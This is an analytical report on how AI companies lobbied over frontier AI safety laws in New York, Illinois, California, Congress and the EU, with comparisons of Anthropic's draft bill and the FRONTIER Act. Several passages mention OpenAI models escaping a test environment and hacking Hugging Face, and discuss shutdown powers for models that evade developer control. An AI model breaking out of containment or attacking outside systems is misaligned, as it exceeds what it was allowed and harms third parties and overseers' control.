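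New York governors can bargain this way because they can sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will change it afterwards, through what are called chapter amendments. Hochul first treated her proposal as a final offer, but legislative leaders won some concessions (City & State, 2025). She signed the act on 19 December. Under the agreement, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). The state also gets a new office to receive the reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). But the amendment passed in 2026 adopted a revenue threshold (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

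Fox News reported that Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from Big Tech. The American Prospect wrote that Hochul had adopted language favoured by technology interests that had recently held fundraisers for her. Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) reported that her draft removed key provisions the industry opposed.

Other evidence complicates this account. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry association, had asked, and that the association preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to SB 53's. A super PAC backed by AI investors was attacking Bores at the time, and one source guessed that it had frightened Hochul. Her spokesperson denied that donations affected her decisions, and Bores had himself held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. She may also have wanted uniform rules.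 Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final agreement because companies that operate in several states would have fewer differences between state rules to deal with.

The bill's sponsors described the same agreement as a victory once Hochul had signed it. The New York State Senate press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) said they had won "despite millions in lobbying by Big Tech firms". Both descriptions are partly true. The companies' opponents got a law, but it was much closer to California's than the bill they had passed was.

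Because Hochul copied California's law, the resemblance between the two laws is not independent evidence of company influence in New York. Companies could secure any concessions they had won in California again in New York just by persuading the governor that the states' laws should match. California's law would then act as an upper limit, although Lapowsky's source said its supporters had meant it as a minimum.

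What happened to New York's audit requirement is less clear. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) states that New York passed the requirement, then removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by industry. Lapowsky's detailed comparison of the June text with Hochul's draft doesn't mention an audit requirement, so legislators may have dropped it earlier.

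### OpenAI's liability bill in Illinois

In early 2026, OpenAI backed SB 3444, an Illinois bill that would have limited the company's liability for catastrophes. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced it on 4 February, according to PPC Land (2026). The bill would have protected a frontier developer from liability if its model caused the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have extended to cases where a model helped someone create a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

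SB 3444 would have taken away liability that developers already faced, whereas SB 53 creates no new liability. To qualify for SB 3444's protection, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan, and it would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Munis (2026) reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that the bill contained no means of enforcing the plan.

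OpenAI told Wired that the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. A defender could add that fear of ruinous lawsuits might stop a developer from releasing a useful model. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that courts usually hold companies responsible for highly dangerous activities, whatever the company's state of mind. It would be very hard to prove that a developer intentionally caused an AI catastrophe, so few victims could have sued successfully. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

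Anthropic opposed SB 3444 as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported a rival bill, SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish public safety and child protection plans and made them liable if a model caused a child severe emotional distress, injury or death. Anthropic was willing to accept more liability, which is some evidence of sincerity. However, it already published a safety plan, and rules on children may burden it less than they burden OpenAI, whose chatbot has a much larger general audience.

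Experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. But OpenAI's support for the bill is a clearer example of self-interest than anything in the record of SB 53, because the bill would give OpenAI a specific legal benefit and require very little in return.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois then passed SB 315, a stricter law than California's, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law draws heavily on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The audits start in 2028, two years earlier than California's committee had proposed. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

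WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reported the main objection, that the bill would require private auditors to make highly subjective judgements without national standards or certifications to guide them. Ninia Linero of TechNet raised it before a committee in May. This is a real difficulty, because two auditors might read the same vague promise differently, but it persuaded few legislators. The Daily Herald reported that the House passed the bill unanimously and that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

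Anthropic criticised the audits in SB 1047 but supported Illinois's SB 315, which also requires audits. It may not have changed its mind, because auditors in Illinois check whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether it has met a broad duty of reasonable care. The developer still decides what to promise in that framework, so it gives up less control.

OpenAI's position is harder to explain as consistent, since it had backed the liability shield only a few months earlier. It may have had several aims in Illinois, or it may have seen that SB 315 would pass and preferred to be on the winning side. The two companies' support shows that they disagreed with TechNet about audits, but not that either of them proposed the audits. Opponents had defeated audits in California only ten months before another large state adopted them.

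### OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems, and to improve the development process's protection against cyberattacks. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

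The hack apparently injured nobody, so it would not count as a reportable loss of control under SB 53's final wording, as amended in September 2025. Under the July 2025 wording, damage to property would have been enough. Another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might still apply, but only if the deception happens outside certain tests and materially increases catastrophic risk.

Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties could create a "moat" around established developers, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. A year earlier, OpenAI had similarly warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs that young companies often could not. But Kimura's objection would be weaker if the new duties applied only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold, because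 most startups would be exempt. Kimura also said that stronger protections might be necessary even if they helped OpenAI.

The request went against OpenAI's interest in one respect. The company said that its own improved safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But since it had already adopted them, it had a reason to want its large competitors to face the same costs and delays, and it also needed to repair its reputation.

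### California's auditing laws of 2026

In September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI audits, neither of which requires developers to undergo one. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a commission to write voluntary safety standards, according to Gizmodo. It also sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

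OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bills. In its statement on the signing, OpenAI promised to advocate for international approaches to deciding when AI development should "slow or stop". Two years earlier, it had opposed SB 1047, arguing in part that the bill would slow innovation.

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, quotes him as saying that California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess the risks. The two laws could also meet part of TechNet's objection in Illinois, since auditors would have published standards to apply and a way to prove their credentials. Developers risk little by supporting the laws, because they can decline a voluntary standard.

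The standards may not stay fully optional in practice. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate outside standards and best practices. If the new commission's work becomes accepted as best practice, a developer that ignores it will have to explain that publicly. Companies will then have good reason to advise the commission, and their advice may affect their duties more than another bill would.

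## Federal proposals drafted by AI companies

A company that dislikes the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois can try to replace all three at once by persuading Congress to pass a federal law. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic circulated a complete draft of such a law on Capitol Hill. Politico obtained the text and published it on 16 October. A draft bill reveals more about a company's aims than a letter does, because a company can ask for strong national standards in a letter without deciding who may stop a dangerous model or how much proof that takes, but it has to settle both when it drafts a bill.

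Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the draft, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, later said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's June 2026 policy plan, the Advanced AI Framework, as a bill. In his statement, which the blog thezvi quotes at length, he added that Anthropic gave the draft to a few congressional offices already working on the subject. If his account is right, the draft is a good example of the free staff work that Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying describes.

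### What Anthropic's draft would do

The June framework would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Many of the draft's duties resemble those in SB 53. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* lists safety frameworks, public reports on new models, whistleblower protections, and reports of critical incidents to the Department of Commerce.

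CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the draft adds outside evaluators, who would register with the department and periodically examine each developer and its models. A developer could pay its own evaluator, provided the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

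The government could then try to block the model, but only if three conditions held:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control.

The figures match those in SB 53, but the list of causes is short. Going by Politico's description, a model that helped someone make a chemical weapon would not qualify.

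Even if all three conditions held, the department could not stop the model on its own and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., for an order. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. No other federal department or official could suspend a model.

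The draft would also override state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation, and incident reporting. That covers most of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the audits Illinois adopted in July. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that states would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights. Cimino added whistleblower protection and the liability rules developed by state courts to this list. However, states would lose any power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

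### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

Critics compared the draft with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill already before the U.S. House of Representatives. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July. The bill grew out of a 269-page discussion draft they had released in June.

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft |
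|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking | Commerce must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and review them every year | Almost none; Commerce cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |
| Licensing of evaluators | Commerce licenses evaluators who prove their independence from the industry, and can revoke the licence | No licence; evaluators register and certify themselves |
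| Shutdown power | The Commerce Secretary can order a halt, and a court can review it later | Commerce must first persuade a federal judge |
| Damage threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Other federal bodies | May not restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk | May not suspend a model |
| Preemption | State duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | The same three subjects, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

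Some of the criticism of Anthropic's draft therefore also applies to the FRONTIER Act. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not regulate a model that might kill only a few people. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power has the same threshold, although it covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons. The objection is too broad, because the threshold in both bills limits the power to stop a model, and developers would still have to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside assessment. Anthropic did not invent the ban on action by other agencies either, since the FRONTIER Act has a similar clause that applies even to the President.

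The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses of its own. Evaluators would judge a developer's precautions good enough if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a model with enormous expected benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster. Officials could raise the thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, but not lower them. Anthropic asked for the same one-way power in its 2024 letter on SB 1047, though nothing shows that the clause came from that letter.

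The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause changed between June and July. The June draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models in general, but only for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). The July bill covers only the three subjects in the table, but it has no end date. At a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was still attacking the earlier version: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection to the length of preemption would apply even more strongly to a bill with no end date.

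### Evaluators chosen by the labs

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, warned that without licences, evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price, because developers choose and pay them. The draft's ban on payments tied to results would not prevent this, because a developer could pay in full for a harsh report and hire a different evaluator the following year.

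Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer also hires its own evaluator. The difference is that an evaluator could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives the evaluator a reason to be strict even if its client would prefer leniency. Fathom, which supports the bill, also argued that competing, licensed evaluators could improve their methods over time without waiting for a new law.

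Bullock thought Anthropic's version was better in some ways. It requires evaluators to work with a developer continuously and gives them better access to information, although he thought the access clause might violate the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches. Hashim also praised Anthropic's provisions on company security, models that break out of containment, and the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

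### Who can stop a model

The sharpest disagreement was over the shutdown power. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would first get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order could last up to 45 days, during which the developer could demand a hearing within the department, but courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A judge could overturn it only if it was unlawful or arbitrary. Disobeying an order could cost the developer $10 million a day.

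Anthropic's draft would require the government to go to a judge before acting. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the draft made him "viscerally angry" and that passing it would leave the public less protected than existing law does. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, called it "astonishingly bad". Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected these reactions on his blog, thezvi, argued that Anthropic seemed more worried that the government would enforce rules against Anthropic than that it might be unable to enforce them against everyone.

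Bullock's verdict was more mixed. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with proposing more than other frontier developers had, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and shutdowns. He also offered the best defence of those weaknesses, arguing that someone who takes the risks seriously might still not trust the executive branch with such powers, because a president who disliked one company could easily abuse them.

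Anthropic had particular reason to worry about that, because the Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026, and in June the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The FRONTIER Act would let a hostile administration stop a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. Requiring a judge's approval would protect Anthropic, but also every other developer, and courts are a normal check on that kind of power.

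Distrust of the administration doesn't explain the rest of the design. Under the draft, judges must give no special weight to an independent evaluator's findings, even though the evaluator is not part of the administration. They must also consider the harm that an order would cause, but the draft has no similar instruction about the harm of leaving a model in use. A defender could answer that a judge who finds an imminent catastrophe has already considered that harm. But the instruction to consider the harm of an order would still give the judge a reason to refuse one after that finding.

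The restriction on states is the hardest part to justify this way. The President does not control state courts, so a company worried only about political abuse in Washington would have had little reason to include it. Calvin pointed out that state courts already have general powers to stop conduct that endangers the public. Eight states suing OpenAI had asked for an order to stop the company from further testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. Depending on its final wording, Anthropic's clause could have ruled out that kind of order.

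### Anthropic's condition for overriding state law

The draft is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, quoted a stricter condition from the same framework, that Congress should override state law only with a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

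Bores argued that the draft failed this test because it was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, for example on reporting deadlines and the types of risk covered. He had also complained that the draft "closely matches" the June framework and so ignored the summer's incidents. These criticisms are in tension, because a draft that closely matches the framework would not be much weaker than it. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that the two matched, telling Politico that the bill represented the framework's proposals.

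Cimino replied that Anthropic would revise the preemption language "to better match the intentions" of the framework. The company wanted to make it clearer that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He therefore accepted that the text did not clearly reflect the company's stated aims. The discrepancy could have been a drafting mistake, but it favoured the company.

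Cimino promised less on the other criticisms. He wanted a meaningful standard of proof before a court could stop a model, and compared the process to emergency powers over workplace safety. Mowshowitz answered that under workplace-safety law, a judge can grant a temporary order before the employer has received notice. Cimino agreed that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power, but he did not propose new wording. He defended the damage threshold on the grounds that it was California's, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider it.

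He also rejected the charge that Anthropic had learned nothing from the summer. The draft would let a court halt a model's use inside the company and would require developers to report any model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems. By his account, developers would have to report an incident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, but it probably wouldn't be serious enough for a court to stop the model. He wrote that Anthropic was still working on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping" and on how the government might slow the industry down.

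Cimino's reason for including any preemption was that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law that does not limit regulation somewhere. That is plausible, but a company that puts the concession in its first draft cannot trade it for anything later. Mowshowitz also objected to the timing, because Democrats looked likely to win the House in November and he feared that Anthropic's bill would help Republicans pass preemption before they lost control.

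Anthropic announced the revision within days of the leak. The critics were able to change the company's advice only because somebody had given the draft to a reporter, and they did so before the company had visibly changed any law.

### OpenAI's requests and the campaign against state laws

OpenAI had asked for federal preemption much earlier, in March 2025, when its submission for President Trump's AI Action Plan proposed relief from the many state AI bills in return for a voluntary partnership with the federal government. OpenAI would have given up little under this proposal. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the Commerce Department's testing centre already works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis.

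The administration pursued the same goal, but Congress repeatedly refused to help. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that in November, Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to add a ban on state AI regulation to the annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

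Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and published a framework in which it opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. The Federal Trade Commission later sought comment on a policy statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out, and critics deny that a president or an agency can cancel a state law without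 one.

The administration could still stop a bill by other means. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Fiefia, a fellow Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but later died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

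The government adopted OpenAI's goal, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced the decision. Senator Ted Cruz led the push for the moratorium, and trade associations and investors also wanted it. Trump said that overregulation by the states threatened investment and that some of their rules forced "DEI ideology" into AI models. He would probably have opposed the state laws even without advice from any one company.

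On 9 September 2026, about seven weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. This was a real change from the voluntary partnership of 2025, but a call for mandatory rules commits a company to little until the company specifies the thresholds, the penalties and who enforces them. Anthropic drew so much criticism in October partly because it had put those details in writing.

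On 29 September, the White House offered a voluntary accord as a substitute for a law. Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it, and a company that breaks it faces bad publicity rather than a fine. Opponents of regulation can cite the accord to argue that a statute is unnecessary. It could also lead to a statute, since legislators have turned voluntary practices into law before, as Wiener did in California. Anthropic still pitched its bill despite signing the accord.

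### Congress after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The elections of 3 November changed his prospects by giving Democrats majorities in both houses from January. As of 2 December, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law. Nobody appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft, and the company does not appear to have published its promised revision. Lawmakers were trying to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, which Republicans had wanted to use for preemption a year earlier.

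Trahan had begun rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and on 19 November she released a summary of a new version that would set a federal minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that she had not yet released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was prepared to go ahead without him.

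Trahan's version moves away from Anthropic's draft on preemption but towards it on AI systems that help build their successors. It would add disclosure and audit duties for these systems. Anthropic's draft had also addressed this risk, which the July bill had not singled out. Trahan may have seen Anthropic's earlier text. But she had other reasons to add the duties, because safety advocates had the same worry and the summer's incidents had made it much more prominent.

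Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, still argues for a single national standard because differing state rules burden small businesses most. That argument is weaker for frontier safety laws, which mostly exempt small businesses. His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

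A federal minimum would give the largest developers much less than they have sought. A weak federal law would not protect them from a strict one in California or Illinois, so they would have to keep lobbying state governments. They could also challenge state laws in court by arguing that those laws differ from the federal rules without being stricter.

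## What released documents show about lobbying on the EU AI Act

The requests to American legislators became public because companies published them, committees filed them or somebody leaked them. In the European Union, the public can also request lobbying papers and meeting notes from officials. Campaigners and journalists did this repeatedly while the EU was writing its AI Act, so readers can compare what companies told officials in private with what they said in public.

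The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then each adopted their own version. Negotiators settled the differences in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Commission's proposal did not cover general-purpose systems, which customers can adapt to many tasks (Fortune, 2023). Frontier developers make these systems, so they had the most at stake when legislators began to consider adding them to the Act.

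### Which contacts leave a record

The Commission has to answer requests for documents, but members of the Parliament do not, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023), by the same group, found that only the members leading work on the bill had to report their meetings with lobbyists. Their assistants, who do much of the drafting, and the diplomats who negotiate in the Council did not have to. Some of the most useful papers became public only because the group requested them from the Swedish government, one of the governments that had received them.

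Meeting registers show that companies had far more access to senior European Commission officials than civil society groups did. Corporate Europe Observatory found that by the autumn of 2023, these officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 with companies or trade associations and 12 with civil society groups. It later put industry's share of meetings for the whole year at 78%.

However, the number of meetings a group has with lawmakers does not show how much influence it had. By January 2023, the consumer organisation BEUC had reported 18 meetings on AI with members of the Parliament and Microsoft had reported 14, but this does not show that BEUC had more effect on the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory also campaigns against corporate lobbying and interprets the documents from that position, although it published the Swedish files in full.

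### OpenAI's 2022 paper

The best documented case began in June 2022, when three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. Perrigo (2023) published the evidence in the TIME article *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, OpenAI worried about general-purpose systems being classed as high-risk. A Commission source complained that the company "did not tell us what good regulation should look like".

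In September, OpenAI argued in a seven-page paper for Commission and Council officials that GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses.

OpenAI objected in particular to a Council draft from June 2022. The draft exempted a developer that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had sufficient reason to think people might misuse the system. OpenAI pointed out that this would encourage developers not to look for misuse. It wanted to exempt developers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked periodically for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. The criticism was sensible, but OpenAI also believed it already qualified for the exemption and wanted to keep it.

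The table compares the paper's five main requests with the Act as adopted in 2024.

| OpenAI's request | Draft it commented on | Final Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt developers that rule out high-risk uses, check for misuse and act on it | No exemption for a developer with reason to expect misuse | General-purpose models are not high-risk by default, but have separate duties | Partly granted |
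| Do not class a system as high-risk because its output could pass for human work; rely on labelling | Parliament's draft report would have done so | No such clause; labelling duty | Granted |
| Require no new assessment after changes that improve safety | New assessment after any change that affects compliance | No exemption for safety changes, but changes planned in the original assessment do not count | Mostly refused |
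| Limit the education and employment categories to systems with a material effect on people's opportunities | Broad categories | Broad categories, with an exemption for systems that do not materially influence decisions | Largely granted |
| Let the Commission add and remove high-risk uses quickly | A Council draft allowed removal as well as addition | The Commission can do both | Granted |

In the request in the last row, OpenAI was backing an existing proposal. The Czech government, which was chairing the Council, had proposed the power to remove high-risk uses in July 2022, and OpenAI welcomed it two months later.

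The paper may have had more effect on the education and employment categories. OpenAI had complained that the Commission's wording might cover software that helps people write job advertisements or exam questions. Two months later, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), the Council of the EU told regulators to consider whether a system's output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that a later exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Many other companies also wanted a narrower definition of high risk, so OpenAI may have contributed only its examples.

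The EU did not immediately grant OpenAI's main request. The Council's text of November 2022 applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, though it left the details to later rules. ChatGPT appeared five days after the date on that text. Its popularity surprised EU legislators, according to Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. In June 2023, the Parliament voted for separate duties for "foundation models", powerful models trained on large amounts of data. A spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI supported the new category. The final Act was lighter on general-purpose models than the drafts OpenAI had criticised, but stricter than the Commission's original proposal.

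Larger companies had made the same argument. In July 2022, Google told the Commission that the high-risk rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for general-purpose systems, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes a US government paper from that autumn, which called such duties "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible". American officials may have taken the argument from Google, or both may have seen independently that a developer cannot foresee every use of its model. Because others made the same argument, nobody can isolate the effect of OpenAI's seven-page document.

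Smaller companies had reason to disagree, because if the developer of a general-purpose model has no duties, the firms that build products on it must do all the compliance work. Mozilla wanted developers and these firms to share responsibility. The software industry association BSA circulated a letter against the new rules, and the European Digital SME Alliance advised its small member companies not to sign. This case comes closer to the theory of raising rivals' costs than anything in the record of SB 1047, although most of the small firms were the developers' customers rather than their rivals.

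### OpenAI's public position

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. Licensing would have been stricter than the European duties OpenAI had resisted, and TIME presented the two positions as contradictory.

OpenAI's paper does contradict Altman's testimony, but less than it seems to. OpenAI wrote the paper eight months earlier, about a much weaker model, and Altman asked for licences only for the most powerful ones. He also criticised the Act openly, telling reporters in London in the month he testified that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply, though he later withdrew the threat.

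Leufer accused OpenAI of boasting about its safety measures and then refusing to let them become a legal minimum. The accusation is slightly unfair, since OpenAI's proposed wording would have made regular checks for misuse a condition of the exemption. But OpenAI would have decided, at least at first, which precautions were reasonable.

OpenAI told Perrigo that it had written the paper at the request of European policymakers, that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then, and that it still supported the EU's goal of making AI safe. If policymakers asked for the paper, it was partly the kind of factual advice that even critics of lobbying accept. But four of the five requests in the paper would have reduced the duties on OpenAI or its customers.

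### Edits from Microsoft, Google and Meta

The papers Sweden released date from autumn 2023, during the trilogues. Meta sent governments a 134-page document in the four-column format that the negotiators used. The first three columns gave the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions, and the fourth, where the negotiators would have entered the agreed text, contained "Meta's suggestion". A government that liked one of Meta's ideas could copy the wording instead of drafting its own.

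Corporate Europe Observatory quotes several of Microsoft's requests, and three of them resemble the final Act:

- Microsoft wanted to remove references to independent experts, and the Act lets developers test their own models.
- It wanted to exempt models that are not on the market, and the Act excludes models used only for research and development before their release.
- It preferred reporting on energy efficiency to reporting on environmental impact, and the Act asks developers to document energy consumption.

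The US government had also lobbied on the first point, suggesting that experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

The three companies lost on copyright. Microsoft called the duty to disclose copyrighted training material "disproportionate and burdensome", and Google and Meta opposed it too. The final Act still requires a public summary of the content used to train a model, and OpenAI now publishes such summaries. The companies probably lost because publishers, musicians and other rights holders had their own lobbies, whereas nobody with comparable money was defending independent testing.

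Another of Microsoft's papers suggests that the company knew what negotiators were discussing. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft urged governments to regulate only the most capable foundation models. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Google asked them to reject that tier a few days after Microsoft's paper, but the Act includes one. Knowing about the discussions would have helped Microsoft time its request, but the company may simply have endorsed what was already likely to happen.

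### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed codes of conduct without sanctions, according to the online Longterm Wiki. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting, and for a time it seemed the whole Act might fail.

France and Germany each had a start-up to protect. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes how Mistral AI, a 22-employee Paris company founded that spring, gained access to the highest levels of government. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. As minister, O had said that "we need more regulation", but as an adviser to Mistral he wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European ones. France's ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues, but he sat on the prime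 minister's advisory committee on AI.

The founder of another French start-up, Dust, went to a dinner on AI with President Emmanuel Macron. He wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and heard the state announce a policy based on it the next. This is an unusually direct account of influence, although he had an obvious interest in seeming influential.

In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. In papers obtained by the group LobbyControl, the company insisted that the law should regulate uses of AI and not the models themselves, and the German government adopted that position. Google and Microsoft had been making the same case for more than a year, but Aleph Alpha, as a German company, could present it as a matter of national interest.

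The governments also had their own motives. In April 2023, before those 12 meetings, an internal memo at the German economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the media were covering AI heavily. France wanted a European competitor to ChatGPT. Ministers with such ambitions might have opposed strict rules even if neither start-up had lobbied them. The companies then gave them examples and technical arguments, which the ministers welcomed.

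The three governments did not get what they had asked for, as the final Act imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models. *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) describes two tiers of duties. All developers must document their models, follow a copyright policy and summarise their training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of the paperwork. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that California chose two years later.

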